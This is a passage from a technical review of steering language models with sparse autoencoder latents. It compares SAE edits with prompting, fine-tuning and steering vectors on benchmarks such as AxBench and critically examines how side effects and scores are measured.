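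In the researchers' tests on the same nine topics, the method averaged 0.470 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.365 for SAE-TS. In the 9B model, the averages were 0.398 and 0.347. The researchers tuned the number of latents, from one to eight, separately for each topic and model, which gave their method an extra setting that SAE-TS lacked. A target built from examples can also still include latents that seem unrelated to the topic. In one ten-latent target for praise, the largest entry was a latent labelled as sentence starters and transitional phrases, and another concerned mathematical notation.

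Unlike Chalnev and colleagues, this team measured how steering Gemma-2 2B affected unrelated abilities, using perplexity on 100 web documents and accuracy on small parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Accuracy followed much the same pattern for all the methods, staying close to normal at steering strengths below 50, falling sharply between 50 and 150, and then approaching zero.

Useful steering may require strengths in the damaging range. The paper gives 80 as the best strength for making the 2B model write about love, well past the point where benchmark scores began to fall. Coherent 33-token continuations therefore didn't mean that the model's other abilities were intact. The comparison also matches the methods by the length of the push, not by on-target effect, so it doesn't show which method does the least damage for the same amount of steering.

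Soo and colleagues' method was the only one they tested that did not slightly raise MMLU-Pro scores at low steering strengths, which they interpret as a sign of precision. With only ten questions per category, that difference could easily be noise. They also did not test effects on related concepts, such as whether steering towards anger changes sadness.

### Training a sparse edit

Another approach is to learn the edit from labelled data. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, first choose 128 latents whose activity best separates two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. They narrow these down with linear classifiers and then train a vector $v$ that changes only the remaining latents. With $z' = z + v$ as the edited code and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ as the average codes of the two classes, the training loss is

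$$\lVert z' - \mu^+\rVert^2 - \lVert z' - \mu^-\rVert^2 + L_{\text{LM}} + \beta\lVert v\rVert_1$$

The first two terms move the code towards the desired class and away from the other. $L_{\text{LM}}$ penalises damage to the generated text, and the last term keeps the edit sparse.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vector made 63.2% of texts positive, compared with 45.6% for a contrastive vector. Lexical diversity rose slightly, whereas it fell with the contrastive vector. Removing the language term from the loss shows how much it contributes:

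| Sentiment steering in Llama-3.1-8B | Successful | Incoherent or off-task |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Trained without the language term | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 13.3% |

This is fairly direct evidence that penalising a side effect during training reduces it. Restricting the edit to relevant latents was not enough, since the version without the language term had the same restriction. But the penalty covers only damaged text, and the protection did not generalise well to other data. On a different set of film reviews, the share of incoherent or off-task outputs rose from 16.7% without steering to 28.7% with it. On TruthfulQA, where the goal was to induce false answers, the share rose from 9.8% to 41.3%.

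The main experiments did not test for effects on related concepts or unrelated abilities. The ten latents with the largest weights in the sentiment vector included ones labelled as legal injunctions and punctuation, which is reason to suspect some spillover.

*Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule with no training. The method compares pairs of contrasting prompts to find latents that are active on only one side. It raises those active only on the desired side by a multiple of their average value, and sets those active only on the undesired side to zero. In Gemma-2 2B, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 100%, compared with 99% for a contrastive vector. Grammar errors rose from 0.78 to 0.95 per hundred tokens, compared with 1.18 for the contrastive vector. The other side-effect measures were readability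 and entropy. None of the three measures would detect a model that had also started to refuse harmless requests.

### Gradient search on attention queries

The most recent of these methods also changes where the edit is made. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a vector that determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) train a separate SAE on the queries of each attention head and edit its latents instead of the residual stream. An edited query changes how the head weights the information already available to it, but the head's output is still a weighted average of that information, which limits how far the edit can directly move the residual stream.

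The method represents each class of output, such as short, safe or long paths through a maze, by the average code $c_k$ of its examples. It converts distances from the current code $z$ into probabilities and changes $z$ step by step to make the target class $T$ more likely:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z - c_j\rVert^2}}, \qquad \nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P_k\, c_k\Big)$$

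With only two classes, the gradient reduces to $2(1 - P_T)(c_T - c_{\text{other}})$. It then points in the same direction as an ordinary contrastive vector computed on SAE codes, and only its strength changes, shrinking as the code comes to resemble the target. The edit stops when the code is close enough. This could reduce spillover by avoiding needlessly large edits, since a fixed vector gives the same push even to an answer that already fits the target.

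In the maze task, the models had to write a path that stayed away from walls. A path that runs into a wall or jumps between cells is invalid, so the task allows an exact check for one kind of side effect. Each table cell gives the success rate and then the rate of rule violations, in percent.

| Model | Contrastive vector on residual stream | Gradient search, ordinary queries | Gradient search, SAE codes |
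|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.2 / 39.6 | 14.8 / 23.5 | 15.2 / 20.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 8.7 / 38.9 | 9.4 / 55.0 | 10.4 / 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 / 39.6 | 9.3 / 45.8 | 9.6 / 43.0 |

The SAE version had the highest success rate in every model. It broke the rules less often than the contrastive vector in Qwen, but more often in Phi and Llama. This seems inconsistent with the paper's description of its violation rates as among the lowest in most settings. The contrastive results for Qwen and Llama are identical in this table, so one of them may be a copying error. Most of the gain in success over the contrastive vector also appears without an SAE. Using SAE codes raised the success rate by at most one percentage point and lowered the violation rate by about three points.

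Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tested the value of sparsity more directly by training otherwise identical autoencoders with a penalty that doesn't produce sparse codes. During steering, the non-sparse codes moved up to 4.9 times as far as the sparse ones relative to the non-target classes. This measures effects on related concepts, but only on the other path types, and it tracks movement in the code rather than changes in the model's answers.

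On TruthfulQA, gradient search raised Qwen's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.675 to 0.741, while a contrastive vector reached 0.691. Gradient search also changed the model's next-token predictions much less, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.002, compared with 0.107 for the contrastive vector. These figures come from the version that edits ordinary queries, so they support adaptive query editing but don't show that the SAE helps.

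## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering vectors

Someone who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to, so SAE edits should be compared with prompting, as well as with fine-tuning and steering vectors built from examples. AxBench, released by Wu and colleagues in January 2025, compared all of these on the same concepts, and SAE latents came out far behind.

### How AxBench scores an answer

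AxBench's 500 concepts for each layer are published labels of Gemma-2 SAE latents. Some are concrete, such as rental services and their equipment, while others are as vague as "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that work the concept in, and the model to be steered supplied 72 ordinary answers. The trained methods learn from these examples. GPT-4o-mini then rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

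$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or zero if any rating is zero.

Wu and colleagues print several answers to a request to explain natural selection, steered towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences:

| Method | What the model wrote | $c$, $i$, $f$ | Ordinary mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An explanation that admires nature as a master artist | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
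| SAE latent | A report on natural selection as a successful event with happy participants | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Trained vector, weak push | A comparison with a playground, then a normal explanation | 0, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The third answer is on topic and readable, but a single zero removes all credit.

The only possible scores above zero are 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, so an average of $s$ means that a fraction between $s/2$ and $s$ of the answers scored above zero. SAE latents averaged 0.165, so between 8% and 17% of their answers were rated above zero on all three ratings. Prompting averaged 0.894, which puts its share between 45% and 89%.

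Individual ratings are noisy. One printed answer is full of picnics and laughter and never mentions evolution, yet it is rated 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, which looks like a judging error or a misprint. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in AxBench's own check, the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as one person's ratings with another's (0.57). Averages over 500 concepts are much more reliable than any single score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also supports the prompting result, reporting 1.079 for the 9B model with its own prompts, compared with 1.075 in AxBench.

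### The baselines and their scores

The main alternatives to SAE latents work as follows:

- For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to mention the concept even where it doesn't fit, and this goes in front of the request.
- LoRA fine-tunes the model on the 72 positive answers by training small additions to some of its weight matrices.
- LoReFT leaves the weights alone and trains small edits to the hidden states at four layers, using the same positive answers.
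- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single direction that both detects the concept and makes the positive answers more likely when added.
- Difference in means is the contrastive vector between the positive and the ordinary examples.

The SAE method adds the decoder direction of the latent that the label came from. The last column gives the share of concepts on which each method beat the SAE method, with ties counted as half.

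| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
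| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | – |

Prompting and LoReFT performed about equally on the 2B model, but prompting did better on the 9B model. Difference in means clearly beat SAE latents at the earlier layer of each model but was only slightly better at the later one. SAE latents also beat several methods that used labelled data, including a linear probe (0.098) and a steering vector trained without a fixed length (0.026).

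Taking the concepts from the SAEs' own labels could put the SAEs at a disadvantage, because every other method learned from the label, or from examples written to fit it, while the SAE entry depended on a latent whose label might be wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the low score. When they used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the average fell slightly, to 0.157. AxBench therefore tests the latent and its label together, and a low score could result from a problem with either.

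### Filtering latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues replied that most of the gap came from choosing the wrong latents. After they removed latents with output scores below 0.1, the rest averaged 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.470 at layer 31, above ReFT-r1's 0.401. For layer 20, they report 90.7% of the best method's performance, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA. It would be 87% against ReFT-r1, the best steering vector at that layer. Even at 87%, filtered latents would be close to methods that need examples for every concept.

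Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered latents with AxBench's unfiltered ones. Their own unfiltered latents already scored well above AxBench's:

| 9B model | AxBench, unfiltered | Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | Arad and colleagues, filtered | Factor from set-up | Factor from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
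| Layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

At layer 31, most of the improvement was present before any filtering. The team suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and sampled text less randomly. They also matched instructions to the type of concept, so maths concepts came up in maths problems, where they fit more naturally.

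Arad and colleagues also average each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Averaging first can only raise scores. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and is rated 2, 0, 2, while another does the reverse and is rated 0, 2, 2. Under AxBench's rule, both score zero. With averaging first, the ratings become 1, 1 and 2, and the concept scores 1.2, although neither answer succeeded. The increase is largest for methods that often get a zero rating, as SAE latents do.

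The baselines did not get the same advantages, because Arad and colleagues copied their scores from AxBench instead of running them in the new set-up. The baselines were also not rescored on the concepts whose latents survived the filter, and the paper doesn't say how many concepts survived. Because the output score favours concepts that fit in one word, the surviving concepts may be easy for every method. At layer 20, the steering score rose unevenly as the filter became stricter, from 0.293 to 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and 0.546. The last jump could partly reflect a small or unusual set of concepts.

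Copying baseline scores from another paper is risky because scores depend heavily on the set-up. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. That study trained LoRA differently and scored answers of 64 tokens instead of 128, and it warns against comparing its scores with AxBench's. Filtering probably improves SAE steering, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 in this experiment, but testing whether it makes latents competitive with trained methods requires rerunning those methods under the same set-up.

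### Topics that people tagged

Jørgensen and Hansen control better for differences in set-up. They steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' published labels, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. When they instead used latents matched to Stack Exchange tags, the scores for several forums came close to the LoRA reference.

Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues state that they also chose the strength separately for each concept. The actual difference is smaller. Jørgensen and Hansen's choices should be less noisy because they chose from 20 strengths using 15 answers at a time, while Wu and colleagues chose from 14 using five.

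Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts were probably easier than AxBench's. Tags such as "dinosaur" and "alcohol" are simpler than many of AxBench's labels, and prompting also scored higher on them, which they attribute to the simpler labels. They also kept only the 50 best matches, which removed topics without a good latent. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the tags, so the near-tie probably compares SAE latents on easier concepts with LoRA on harder ones.

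Easier concepts are only part of the explanation. On the concept rating alone, the matched latents closed most of the gap with prompting, while random latents under their published labels still scored well below it. The matched latents put their topics into the text, but their overall scores were still lower than prompting's, so much of the remaining gap must come from answers that lost relevance or fluency. For example, with a China latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer received a concept rating of 2 but an instruction rating of 0, which made its overall score 0.

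The judge sometimes missed the concept too. It gave a concept rating of 0 when a latent tagged "cavalry" made the model explain that a horse was ready to eat. In a small trial, students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable when testing whether a latent represents a concept, but it matters less when choosing a method. Prompting remains ahead in both replies. Prompting's AxBench scores on the 9B model are about twice those of the filtered latents.

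### What a high score leaves out

AxBench includes related concepts only in a separate test of detection. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini finds related words that have another meaning and writes passages using that meaning. For baseball, this could be a passage about bats, the animals, and a good detector should not activate on it. SAE latents scored 0.695 on the detection test and difference in means scored 0.942, where guessing would score 0.5.

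The steering test measures a trade-off with the model's capabilities but doesn't explicitly test off-target concepts, as Shi and colleagues note. An edit to a gender latent could therefore get a perfect score while also changing the model's answers about age. The judge has to ignore how informative an answer is when rating its relevance, so a wrong answer on the right topic loses no points. The benchmark also gives higher scores to a model that brings up the concept in every answer, which many users would consider a side effect.

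*MAxBench* (2026) extends AxBench with a measure of how varied the answers are, because a steered model can mention a concept in the same way every time. Prompting scored 1.54 for diversity, while difference in means and ReFT-r1 both scored 1.34. On AxBench's original measure, prompting scored 1.77, difference in means 0.56 and ReFT-r1 0.37. AxBench had ranked ReFT-r1 above difference in means, so the ranking of steering vectors is less stable than prompting's lead over them.

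Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used AxBench's three ratings to test their gradient search on a different task: writing at each of the six levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme. The search with SAE codes had the best score at five levels, but the gain over ordinary attention queries was sometimes tiny, as at the "Evaluate" level (1.399 versus 1.389).

### Comparisons at the same effect

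AxBench reports each method at the strength with the best overall score, so methods can differ in both their on-target effect and their damage. A fairer test of specificity fixes one and compares the other. If $T_m(\alpha)$ is the on-target effect of method $m$ at strength $\alpha$, and $O_m(\alpha)$ is its off-target effect, the comparison for a chosen target $t$ is

$$O_m(\alpha_m), \quad \text{where } T_m(\alpha_m) = t$$

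AxBench tested steering methods at a range of strengths, which allows a limited comparison between them at equal ratings for following instructions. At any given rating, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating of the steering methods compared.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on both Gemma-2 models and plotted the concept rating against the average loss on eleven measures. These include AxBench's relevance and fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, false refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. The next table gives changes on the 0 to 2 scales for 50 concepts in the 2B model. A-PSR is the version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* that edits every layer and learns how strongly to steer at each token.

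| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.197 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.475 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.585 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 0.562 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.606 |

In the table, difference in means seems to harm relevance less than A-PSR does, but it produced only a quarter of the concept gain, so the two methods should be compared at matched concept gain. Prompting had a larger effect than difference in means and did less damage on every measure in the table. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, difference in means added the concept about as well as in English but did more than twice the damage to relevance.

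A-PSR overtook prompting on AxBench's overall score. But when Yang and colleagues averaged all eleven measures, no steering method had both a larger on-target effect and smaller side effects than prompting, in either model. They repeated the calculation with a million random sets of weights. The result held for at least 99.8% of the sets when no measures were favoured, and for 89 to 92% when a few measures received most of the weight. Steering can still have a stronger effect than prompting, but with larger side effects.

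SAE latents are among the methods that don't train the edit itself, which generally had worse trade-offs. The published version of this table omits them because they raised the overall score by less than 0.1. Yang and colleagues used one strength for all concepts, which probably hurts SAE latents because different latents need very different strengths. The eleven measures also don't include concepts related to each target.

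The best evidence in favour of SAEs comes from Cho and colleagues, who compared their method with fine-tuning on MMLU, where the two reached similar accuracy. They measured the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong:

$$\text{side-effect ratio} = \frac{\text{right to wrong}}{\text{right to wrong} + \text{wrong to right}}$$

The SAE edit changed 879 answers and made 182 of them worse, a share of 0.21. Fine-tuning changed 2,724 answers and its share was about twice as high, which implies that it made roughly 1,100 correct answers wrong. This difference is large, given that the two methods had nearly the same on-target effect. However, the comparison covers only the test that both methods were trying to improve, so it is weak evidence about other abilities. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the same SAE method corrected 51 answers and made 40 correct ones wrong.

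Comparisons with other steering vectors also depend on what the researchers match. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, studied edits to refusal behaviour. In Gemma-2 9B, SAE edits seemed more efficient than an ordinary vector spread across all layers, but less efficient than one confined to the SAE's layer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 27B, SAE edits kept a large advantage, but only over the vector spread across all layers.

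Steering methods can also be compared by their on-target effects at equal levels of damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared contrastive vectors with random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The contrastive vectors moved behaviour towards the target by 0.124 on average, while the random directions barely moved it. The same control would suit SAE latents, because it separates specific effects from general disruption better than matching vector length does.

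### When an SAE edit is still worth using

A lack of labelled data is a weaker reason to use an SAE than it may seem, because if someone can describe a concept, a language model can write AxBench's 144 training examples for less than a cent. Yang and colleagues found that difference in means kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, as in OpenAI's search for the causes of emergent misalignment.

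Latent steering is also useful for testing a latent's label. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production, but value it as a causal check on what a latent represents. Prompting can't provide that check because it doesn't show what any particular latent does.

SAE edits may also work well for suppressing a narrow behavior. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 case study in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. Clamping a latent to zero affects only the tokens where it is active, so clamping one that responds only to the unwanted pattern leaves most other text unchanged.

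An edit can also back up an unreliable prompt, as it did in the tests of output language after an English passage. Before using an SAE edit, it makes sense to test a prompt and a difference-in-means vector on the same concepts, with the same judge, and compare the side effects of all three methods when their on-target effects are equal.
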